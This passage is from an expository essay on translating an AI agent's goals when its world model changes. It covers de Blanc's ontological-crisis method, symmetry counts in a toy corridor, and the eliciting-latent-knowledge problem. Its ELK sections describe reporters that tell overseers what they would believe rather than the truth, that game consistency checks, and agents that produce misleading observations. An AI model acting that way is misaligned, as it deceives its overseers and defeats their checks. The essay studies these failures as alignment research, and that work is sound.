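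If the actions have to keep their names, only one map remains. Cells 1 and a are the only cells where "left" has no effect, so the map must pair them, and each step to the right determines another pair.

The table adds two more goals, standing in the third cell and standing at either end. The last three columns give the number of different translated utility functions.

| What the map has to preserve | Maps | "Right end" | "Third cell" | "Either end" |
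|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (any one-to-one pairing) | 24 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Observations only | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Transitions only, action names free | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Transitions only, action names fixed | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The two middle rows each leave two maps, but the goal "right end" is ambiguous in only one row, because reversing the corridor affects that goal and exchanging the middle cells does not. Both changes move the third cell, so a goal there is ambiguous in both rows. Neither change affects the goal of standing at either end.

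Only one map preserves both the observations and the transitions, even if we can rename the actions. Reversing the corridor would turn the observation "left end" into "right end", and swapping the middle cells would break the transitions. But if we can rename the observations too, reversal is possible again and the goal "right end" has two translations. From the structure alone, we can tell that the corridor has two ends but not which is the right end.

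An isomorphism can therefore be informative without determining the goal. If each of two actions leads to a definite next cell, there are 4⁸ = 65,536 transition tables for four cells, and only 24 of them match the corridor. Allowing the actions to be renamed adds no others, because swapping their names has the same effect as reversing the corridor. Saying that the new model matches the old one under some naming of the actions excludes the other 65,512 tables, but it doesn't determine which end the agent should go to.

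### A walker that went backwards

The same ambiguity arises when researchers want one simulated robot, the learner, to imitate another, the expert, that has a different body. In *Cross-Domain Imitation Learning via Optimal Transport*, Fickinger, Cohen and colleagues (2021) do not specify which states of the two robots correspond. They measure the distances between the situations each robot passes through, and reward the learner when its pattern of distances agrees with the expert's. They prove that if the two problems match in the right way, the policy that maximizes this reward has the same distances between its situations as an optimal policy.

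In one experiment, the learner's maze was a mirror image of the expert's. Every policy with the same internal distances as an optimal policy also reached the exit, and the learner succeeded. In another, a walking robot learned from a single run by a simulated cheetah. Running forward and running backward have the same internal distances, and the walker learned one or the other depending on the random seed. The symmetries that the method left open didn't affect whether the learner reached the exit, but they could turn running forward into running backward.

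Fickinger and colleagues point out that in practice one can try several seeds until one gives an optimal policy. This works, but someone who already knows which way is forward has to watch the walkers and pick the right one.

A few known correspondences would also help. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, mentions a method that starts from some pairs of matching points in the two domains. In the corridor, with action names free, one such pair is enough to determine the map, because reversal moves all four cells. Without any structure, knowing that b corresponds to cell 2 still leaves six maps, and the right end could be a, c or d.

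Kim, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Domain Adaptive Imitation Learning*, use shared tasks instead. Given demonstrations of several tasks in both domains, they look for maps of states and actions that work for every task, and they expect that more tasks will usually leave fewer such maps. How much a task helps depends on its symmetry. Demonstrations of walking to the right-hand end in both corridors would rule out reversal, but any number of demonstrations of walking to the nearest end would not. The method also requires knowing in advance which tasks in the two domains correspond. An agent that has only one goal and is trying to find that goal's counterpart cannot start with this knowledge.

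### Fixed motors and sensors

De Blanc's own method does not reverse the corridor, although he set out to rely on structure. His models have a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent sends a *motor symbol*, such as "left", the model moves to a new hidden state, and the agent receives a *sensor symbol*, such as "right end". For each motor symbol x, a matrix Tˣ gives the probability of moving from any state to any other. Another matrix, A, gives the probability of each sensor symbol in each state.

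He requires φ to depend only on the structure of the models, so the labels on the hidden states don't matter. But he treats the motor and sensor symbols as fixed features of the agent's body, and considers only models that use the same symbols.

Because two models may match only roughly, φ can be stochastic, which means that it can divide a state of N among several states of M with different probabilities. De Blanc adds a second map in the other direction and writes it φ⁻¹, although it need not be an exact inverse. Let T₀ and A₀ belong to the old model and T₁ and A₁ to the new one. Each model should be able to simulate the other:

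- **Transitions.** If we translate a state of N into M, apply x there and translate the result back, we should get nearly the same prediction as if we had applied x in N. So φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ should be close to T₁ˣ for every motor symbol x, and φT₁ˣφ⁻¹ should be close to T₀ˣ.
- **Observations.** If we translate a state of N into M and predict what the agent will see, we should get nearly the same prediction as in N. So A₀φ should be close to A₁, and A₁φ⁻¹ should be close to A₀.

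De Blanc measures each mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how poorly one probability distribution approximates another, and searches for the two maps that minimize the total. The conditions on observations above follow his explanation in words. The paper's formula multiplies each of them by an extra φ or φ⁻¹, which is impossible in the corridor because φ⁻¹ has four columns and A₀φ has three rows.

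Both conditions depend on the fixed symbols. The same x appears on both sides of the first. In the second, comparing A₀φ with A₁ makes sense only if each row stands for the same sensor symbol in both models. Because the symbols are fixed, the agent can state that "left" leads from c to b before it starts looking for φ. State labels have no such role, so they can be left out without loss.

De Blanc describes his criterion as partly based on *bisimulation*, a concept from computer science. *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026) explains that classical bisimulation compares two states by whether each action has the same effect in both. A homomorphism between decision problems is more permissive, because an action in one state can correspond to a different action in another. In the corridor, this is the difference between the last two rows of the table.

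When the agent discovers that the corridor has five cells, no isomorphism exists between its old model and the new one. De Blanc ran his search ten times from random starting values. The best result mapped each end of the new corridor to the matching end of the old one, the second cell to the old second, and the fourth to the old third. It split the middle cell almost equally between the old second and third. The goal "right end" therefore moved to the right end of the longer corridor, which he thought most plausible. The goal "third cell" would have given the fourth cell a utility of 1 and the middle cell about 0.5.

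De Blanc also observes that translating a state to the other model and back nearly recovers it. This is true of the two ends, but the second and fourth cells of the longer corridor return to themselves with a probability of only about 0.72, and the middle cell with 0.28.

If the symbols had not been fixed, the mirror image of de Blanc's map, with "left" and "right" swapped and the two end sensors swapped, would have scored exactly as well. The method would then have given no reason to send the agent to the right end rather than the left. So de Blanc relied on the agent's sensors and motors to translate its goals, although he did not want to define those goals by what the agent perceives.

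He left open what to do when an agent's sensors or motors are replaced. Based on the counts for the corridor, it seems safer to replace one set at a time. An agent with new motors can still use its old sensors to tell the two ends apart, and an agent with new sensors can do so if it still knows which motor moves it left. If both sets are new and the agent knows only how their symbols are related to one another, it can't tell which end is which.

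Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, also hold a set of observations fixed, in their case to infer the values of a person evaluating an AI system. In their model, the person scores an observation, such as a video, by adding up the value to her of each feature she believes it shows. Lang and Forré prove that if we describe the system's behaviour with different features, we can still represent whatever she might value, provided that a linear translation from our features to hers agrees with her beliefs about the observations.

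We may still be unable to tell from her scores what she values. Suppose that, for each video, she believes either that a robot hand is near a ball and grasping it or that it is doing neither. If she gives the first kind of video 10 points and the second none, we cannot tell whether she values nearness or grasping, or how she would rate a hand that is near the ball but not grasping it. Lang and Forré show that such ambiguity disappears if her beliefs about the observations vary enough to cover, in a linear sense, every combination of features that can occur.

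### Symmetries that no experiment can reveal

Fixing the symbols doesn't always leave just one map. Suppose the corridor is a ring of four rooms that look alike, and the agent can move clockwise or anticlockwise. Even if "clockwise" has to keep its meaning, we can turn the ring by one, two or three rooms without changing any transition or observation. Including the map that moves nothing, there are four automorphisms, and only that map preserves the goal of standing in room 3. The goal therefore has four translations, as many as it would have if the map had to preserve nothing.

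Such cases always involve states that the agent cannot tell apart by experiment. If an automorphism fixes every symbol and moves state s to state t, then any series of actions produces the same observations with the same probabilities, whether the agent starts in s or t.

The ring also shows that two of de Blanc's requirements can conflict. He wants φ to depend only on structure, and he wants it to be an isomorphism whenever the models are isomorphic. But a map that depends only on the ring's structure has to treat all its rooms alike, so it must match each new room to each of the four old rooms with probability one quarter. This map is not an isomorphism, and it makes every room equally good. His search procedure would instead settle on one of the four isomorphisms, but the random starting values would determine which one, as they did for the walker.

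An agent in the ring could do better if it knew where it was. If it was in room 2 before it changed models and has not moved since, it can pair room 2 with the room it is in now, which determines how the other rooms pair up. De Blanc's criterion compares only transitions and observations, so it does not use this information. An agent that had lost track of its position could not make this pairing, so the four translations would remain equally good for it, even if its programmer had chosen room 3 because of something there that the agent cannot observe.

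## What could fix the intended translation when values concern unobserved things

### A coin in a sealed box

Suppose a sealed box in the four-cell corridor contains a coin that never affects anything the agent sees or does. The agent's model now has eight states, one for each combination of a cell and a side of the coin. Even if every action and observation keeps its meaning, swapping heads and tails throughout the model is an automorphism. A preference for heads therefore has two translations into an isomorphic model, while the goal of standing at the right end still has one.

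People also care about things they never see. *The Pointers Problem* describes a hypothetical AI that shows someone pictures of two possible worlds and asks which she prefers. In one, a genocide is taking place in a distant country. If the pictures don't show it, she will probably rank the worlds about equally, even though she would prefer the one without the genocide. Unlike the coin, a genocide leaves traces somewhere, even if she never looks at them.

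Suppose the new model calls the coin's two states p and q. We can add facts to the example and see which of them settle whether p is heads.

An unobserved thing's causal effects can fix the translation. If a box hums more often when the hidden coin inside is tails up than when it is heads up, swapping heads and tails changes how often the agent should expect to hear the hum, so only one translation preserves the observations. This works only if both models include the link between the coin and the hum. If the hum appears only in the new model, where p causes it, nothing in the old model determines whether p is tails.

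A record can also settle the translation, but less directly. Suppose a note on the wall says how someone placed the coin, and the agent thinks such notes are right 95 per cent of the time. Neither the note nor the coin ever changes, so a map that preserves only transitions and observations can exchange heads and tails in every state, only where the note reads "heads", only where it reads "tails", or nowhere. Of these four maps, only the one that exchanges nothing also preserves the agent's probabilities, which connect the note with the coin. De Blanc's criterion doesn't use those probabilities, so the note wouldn't help unless the models also covered the placing of the coin. A note inside the box doesn't help, because we can exchange what it says along with the coin.

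A stipulated name is the weakest of the three. Writing "heads" next to one state in each model selects a single map, but so would choosing a map at random. A programmer who writes the new model herself can decide that p stands for heads. But if the agent learned the model from data, nothing in the data made p stand for heads rather than tails, so she has no fact to base the label on.

The ambiguity may be harmless until the agent gains a new ability. Suppose the goal is to stand at the right end if the coin is heads and at the left end if it is tails, and the agent considers heads and tails equally likely. Standing at either end then has an even chance of success under both translations. In general, if an automorphism preserves the agent's probabilities and all actions and observations, every policy has the same expected utility under both translations. But suppose the agent gains a button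 that puts the coin in state p. If its goal is instead for the coin to be heads, pressing the button guarantees success under one translation and failure under the other.

### The evidence for the new model

De Blanc constructs the map φ from the two models alone. But an agent usually changes its model because of something it has observed, and the same evidence often suggests how to translate.

Special relativity is a good example. In Newton's physics, relative velocities can have any size, whereas in relativity they cannot exceed the speed of light, c. The new theory also gives a rule for combining velocities u and v in the same direction:

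(u + v) / (1 + uv/c²).

In special relativity, two velocities of 0.6c combine to about 0.88c, not 1.2c. Two velocities of 100 kilometres an hour still combine to 200, to within a few trillionths of a kilometre an hour, so an agent that wants a parcel to travel at 50 kilometres an hour can keep this goal. The translation from Newtonian to relativistic velocity rests on observation, since people measure velocity with the same clocks and rulers as before. It also rests on relativity's causal explanation of why those instruments seemed to confirm Newton.

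Other goals are harder to translate. Suppose the agent wants people to enjoy as many hours of pleasure as possible. In relativity, a traveller's clock and a clock on earth can record different numbers of hours for the same trip. At about 87 per cent of the speed of light, 80 happy years on the traveller's clock take 160 years on the earth clock. The agent therefore has a reason to put happy people on fast spaceships if earth hours count, but not if the traveller's hours do. Both translations agree with the old goal at everyday speeds, and relativity explains how they are related but doesn't determine which one the programmer wanted.

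The evidence may also be incomplete. An agent could discover the fifth cell in de Blanc's corridor by noticing that crossing the corridor takes four steps instead of three. This shows that there are three middle cells rather than two, but not which of them is new. If the agent had seen someone move the right-hand wall back, it would know which cell was new.

None of this evidence concerns the sealed coin. But an agent that edits its old model can leave the part about the coin alone. The model's history then settles which state is heads, even though the coin has no effects. The causal link here runs from the old model to the new one, not from the coin to the agent. This does not help an agent that trains a new network from scratch on the same observations. Researchers might preserve some of this continuity within a single network by interpreting it repeatedly during training and tracking how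 each part develops, provided that no change is too sudden to follow.

### Preferences about how to extend preferences

Even a correct map between states may give the wrong utilities. Suppose the agent's world is a line with ten positions, numbered 0 to 9, and the utility of each position is its number. The agent then discovers that there are 100 positions, numbered 0 to 99, and that each old position covers ten new ones. If φ sends each new position to the old one that contains it, utility rises in steps. The agent is indifferent between 40 and 49 but gains a whole unit by moving from 49 to 50. A programmer who wanted the agent to go as far along the line as possible would presumably prefer utility to rise steadily.

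One proposal is to give the agent preferences about utility functions. The agent would choose the new function it ranks highest among those whose average over each group of ten positions equals the old utility. If it prefers smooth functions, it can choose (x − 4.5)/10, where x is the new position. This function rises by a tenth of a unit at each step, and its average over positions 40 to 49, for example, is 4.

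De Blanc's map is stochastic, so it need not produce a staircase. It could map position 49 partly to old position 4 and partly to old position 5, giving it a utility in between. Such a map could even make utility rise steadily from 0 to 9, but it could not also preserve the average of every group. An average of old utilities is never more than 9, so if the last ten positions average 9, each must have a utility of exactly 9, and the agent will not care which of them it reaches. It is also unclear whether de Blanc's search would find a smooth map here, because each step now covers a tenth of the old distance, and he left time steps of different sizes as an open problem.

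Besides smoothness, such preferences might favour symmetry or simplicity. None of the three helps with the coin:

- *Smoothness* requires similar utilities for states that an action can connect. No action connects heads with tails, so it has no bearing on them.
- *Symmetry* favours utility functions that stay the same under any exchange compatible with the agent's actions. Exchanging heads and tails is compatible with them, so symmetry favours not caring about the coin. This removes the goal instead of translating it.
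- *Simplicity* favours functions that a short, fast program can compute. Preferring p is exactly as simple as preferring q.

These preferences come from the programmer's intentions. Smoothness is sometimes a mistake. If positions 0 to 4 lie in one country and 5 to 9 in another, and the goal is to be in the second country, utility should jump at the border. The structure of an old goal also can't determine attitudes to something entirely new. Suppose a robot prefers a certain amount of one resource to an even chance of twice as much. If it discovers a second resource, it has no reason to be equally cautious about the new one unless someone has told it how to extend its caution.

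De Blanc's own criterion also involves choices that structure does not determine. In a LessWrong discussion entitled *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, one commenter asks why he measures mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which can change if one swaps the two distributions. The choice of measure does not matter when the models are isomorphic, because every reasonable measure gives a perfect match a score of zero, but different measures may favour different maps when the models match only roughly. Another commenter considers any search for an algorithm premature because the problem raises so many hard philosophical questions.

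### Keeping the old model

The agent could avoid translation by keeping its old model and explaining every new observation in the old terms. Its utility function would then apply as before, and so would even its preference about the coin, because "heads" would still be the same variable.

This works only if the old model can accommodate the new observations. Suppose the agent keeps a model in which the corridor has four cells but one step in ten fails. It can explain a four-step crossing as three successful steps and one failure, which has a probability of about 22 per cent. If twenty crossings in a row take exactly four steps, the model gives that result a probability below one in ten trillion. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* raises the general worry that "locking" an agent's concepts might limit its ability to learn. A more flexible old model could fit the observations better, but perhaps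 only by using its variables in ways the programmer never intended. The utility function would then have the same formula but would no longer reward what she wanted.

A compromise is to predict with a new model and evaluate with the old one. The agent would use the new model to forecast its observations, use the old model to infer the state of the world from them, and look up the utility of that state. This preserves what the old model's terms meant, but the agent would pursue any observations that indicate a high-utility state under the old model, and the new model may include ways to produce them without reaching that state. If the agent knows that a mirror at the left end would look just like the right end, and the old model has no mirrors, then putting up a mirror counts as reaching the goal.

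### Two reporters that agree in training

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) examines this danger through the example of an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the AI, the predictor, forecasts what a camera will show after any series of actions, and people judge plans by these forecasts. A plan that lets a thief replace the diamond with a good fake could look perfect. But to forecast the video correctly, the predictor presumably has to represent the theft. The researchers therefore want to train a second part, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" from the predictor's internal state. They can train it only on cases where people are confident of the answer.

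Two different reporters could result. The *direct translator* converts the predictor's variables into the ones people use. For example, if the predictor has a variable for what is at each point in space, the direct translator finds the point where the diamond is and checks whether it is inside the vault. The *human simulator* looks only at the actions and the predicted video and works out what a person who saw them would believe.

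If people label every training case correctly, the two reporters give identical answers throughout training. They disagree later, when a theft fools the camera. If people mislabel some training cases, the human simulator fits the data better because it makes the same mistakes.

Christiano and colleagues look for a criterion, other than the answers themselves, that would favour the direct translator, but they find a possible counterexample to every proposal. A penalty on complexity might count against the human simulator, which has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, but that model has a fixed size, whereas translation may become more complicated as the predictor grows. Penalties on computing time have the same problem. The reporter's answers could also be checked for consistency across many cases, but a bad reporter could learn to give whatever answers pass the check. The Alignment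 Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses rewarding reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's state. A bad reporter could satisfy this by using that state as a source of random numbers to pick among the possibilities that a person would consider.

Requiring the reporter to translate would not be enough either. A third kind of reporter could work out what a person would say and then choose an interpretation of the predictor's variables that makes that answer true. This is Putnam's ideal-theory argument with a trainer's answers in place of the theory. Someone therefore has to fix the interpretation before seeing which answers it needs to produce.

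*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves a general limit on training by feedback. Suppose the evaluator (a person or system that judges answers) makes no mistakes in training but would make some in other circumstances. A training method that depends only on behaviour, and has no preference among equally capable agents, may then produce an agent that simulates the evaluator instead of an honest one, because both are optimal in every training case. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that an agent can learn to predict, every sufficiently capable agent simulates the evaluator.

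The proof assumes that the agent and its developers already share variables and the names for them, so shared names do not solve the problem. Even if "diamond" refers to diamonds, feedback cannot guarantee that the agent will report where it believes the diamond is rather than where the evaluator would think it is.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) tries to make better use of observation by training a language model on evaluators of different quality and telling it which quality to expect. The hope is that the model will later answer as it would for an ideal evaluator. This training gives the model evidence about how answers should change as oversight improves. But the model could extrapolate from that evidence either to the truth or to the opinion of an excellent evaluator whom a clever theft would still deceive, and training data that fit both don't determine which it learns.

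A causal approach looks more promising. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes to start with cases in which the diamond appears on camera because it is really there. Researchers would look in the predictor's workings for an explanation of why it forecasts stable pictures of a diamond. They would then check whether the same explanation applies to its forecast for a new plan. Normally the pictures are stable because light reflects off a stable arrangement of atoms. If a thief swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the picture stays the same for a different reason, so the case would fail the test even if the fake were an atom-for-atom replica.

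This approach resembles Smithson's answer to Newman, because it picks out the diamond as part of what explains the pictures. Researchers would not need to translate the word "diamond", but they would need an exact definition of "explanation", which the Alignment Research Center did not yet have. They would also have to decide which changes to the explanation matter, since a new camera or lamp might change it too.

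The Alignment Research Center suggests a small test in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. A pattern called a glider can travel diagonally across the grid and trigger one sensor and, 200 steps later, another. Two separate gliders could trigger the sensors at the same interval by coincidence. A successful method would use the workings of a predictor to tell these cases apart, even though the sensor readings are the same.

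Unlike a hidden theft, the sealed coin affects nothing, including what the predictor has to compute. Christiano and colleagues count having observable effects that people roughly understand as one informal sign that an AI knows about something, though not as a strict requirement. Even so, a predictor trained on the corridor doesn't need a variable that represents the coin, so even a perfect direct translator might have nothing to translate.

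### Variables that another model must contain

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when someone can be sure that another model contains a counterpart of a given variable. They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who assign the same probabilities to two observable things, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different hidden, or *latent*, variables. They define two conditions:

- *Mediation.* Once we know the latent variable, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so learning one tells us nothing more about the other.
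- *Redundancy.* X₁ alone determines the value of the latent variable, and so does X₂ alone.

A *natural latent* meets both conditions. For example, temperature is approximately a natural latent for two separate regions of gas in equilibrium. We can estimate it accurately from either region, and once we know it, learning the details of one region gives us almost no further information about the other.

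Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Alice's latent variable is natural, Bob's latent variable determines it, provided that Bob's meets the mediation condition. In the exact case with finitely many values, the proof is short:

1. By redundancy, we can calculate Alice's variable from X₁ by some rule f₁, and from X₂ by some rule f₂. The two results always agree.
2. Fix the value of Bob's variable. By mediation, X₁ and X₂ are now independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too.
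3. Two independent quantities that always agree cannot vary. So each value of Bob's variable fixes a single value of Alice's.

No other latent variable that meets the mediation condition has this guarantee. Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent variable, since conditioning on either makes the two independent. Alice's variable is a function of his in both cases only if each observable determines it on its own, which is the redundancy condition.

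The translation does not allow a swap like that of heads and tails, because f₁ and f₂ start from things that both agents observe. The theorem relies on a structural fact about probabilities, but its content comes from observables fixed in advance. The theorem could help de Blanc's agent with its original problem, keeping a room at a certain temperature. If the agent's quantum model explains why different parts of the room agree in temperature, the model's latent variables must contain the temperature.

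The theorem also allows for some error. In one of Wentworth and Lorell's examples, someone who knows nothing about a coin's bias tosses it 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then tosses it another 1,000 times. Knowing the second batch leaves an average uncertainty of only about 0.058 bits about which side came up more often in the first, compared with one bit for a fair toss. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the coin's bias would leave an average uncertainty of at most about 0.12 bits.

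The same bound applies to the sealed coin. Without any traces, the coin isn't a natural latent, and Bob can leave it out of his model. A single note on the wall doesn't change this, because he can model the note without including the coin. The note could break the earlier tie between two models that both had a variable for the coin, but it can't guarantee that Bob's model has one.

Now suppose there is also a photograph, and each record is right 99 per cent of the time, with independent errors. The coin is then approximately a natural latent for the two records. If Bob uses a latent variable that fully explains why the records agree, that variable must determine how the coin was placed, with at most about 0.16 bits of uncertainty left. But if somebody might have turned the coin over afterwards, this guarantee covers only how it was first placed.

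The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂. Agents often change models because the old one predicted something wrongly, so they must choose observables that both models predict correctly. The theorem also assumes that Alice and Bob agree on how to divide what they observe into X₁ and X₂, but natural latents do not exist for every division. Wentworth and Lorell point out that the agents still need to work out which words refer to which natural latents. This depends partly on what speakers intend.

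The choice of observables matters a lot in the diamond case. If X₁ and X₂ are pictures from two cameras, and a good fake would fool both, the natural latent is at best whether something in the vault looks like a diamond. If they are instead the results of testing the stone's hardness and searching the thief's bag, each might reveal whether the diamond is still there. The person who cares about the outcome also need not ever look at the observables. A genocide leaves graves, empty houses and missing relatives, and if each of these is enough to reveal it, any model that explains why they occur together must contain a variable that determines whether it happened.
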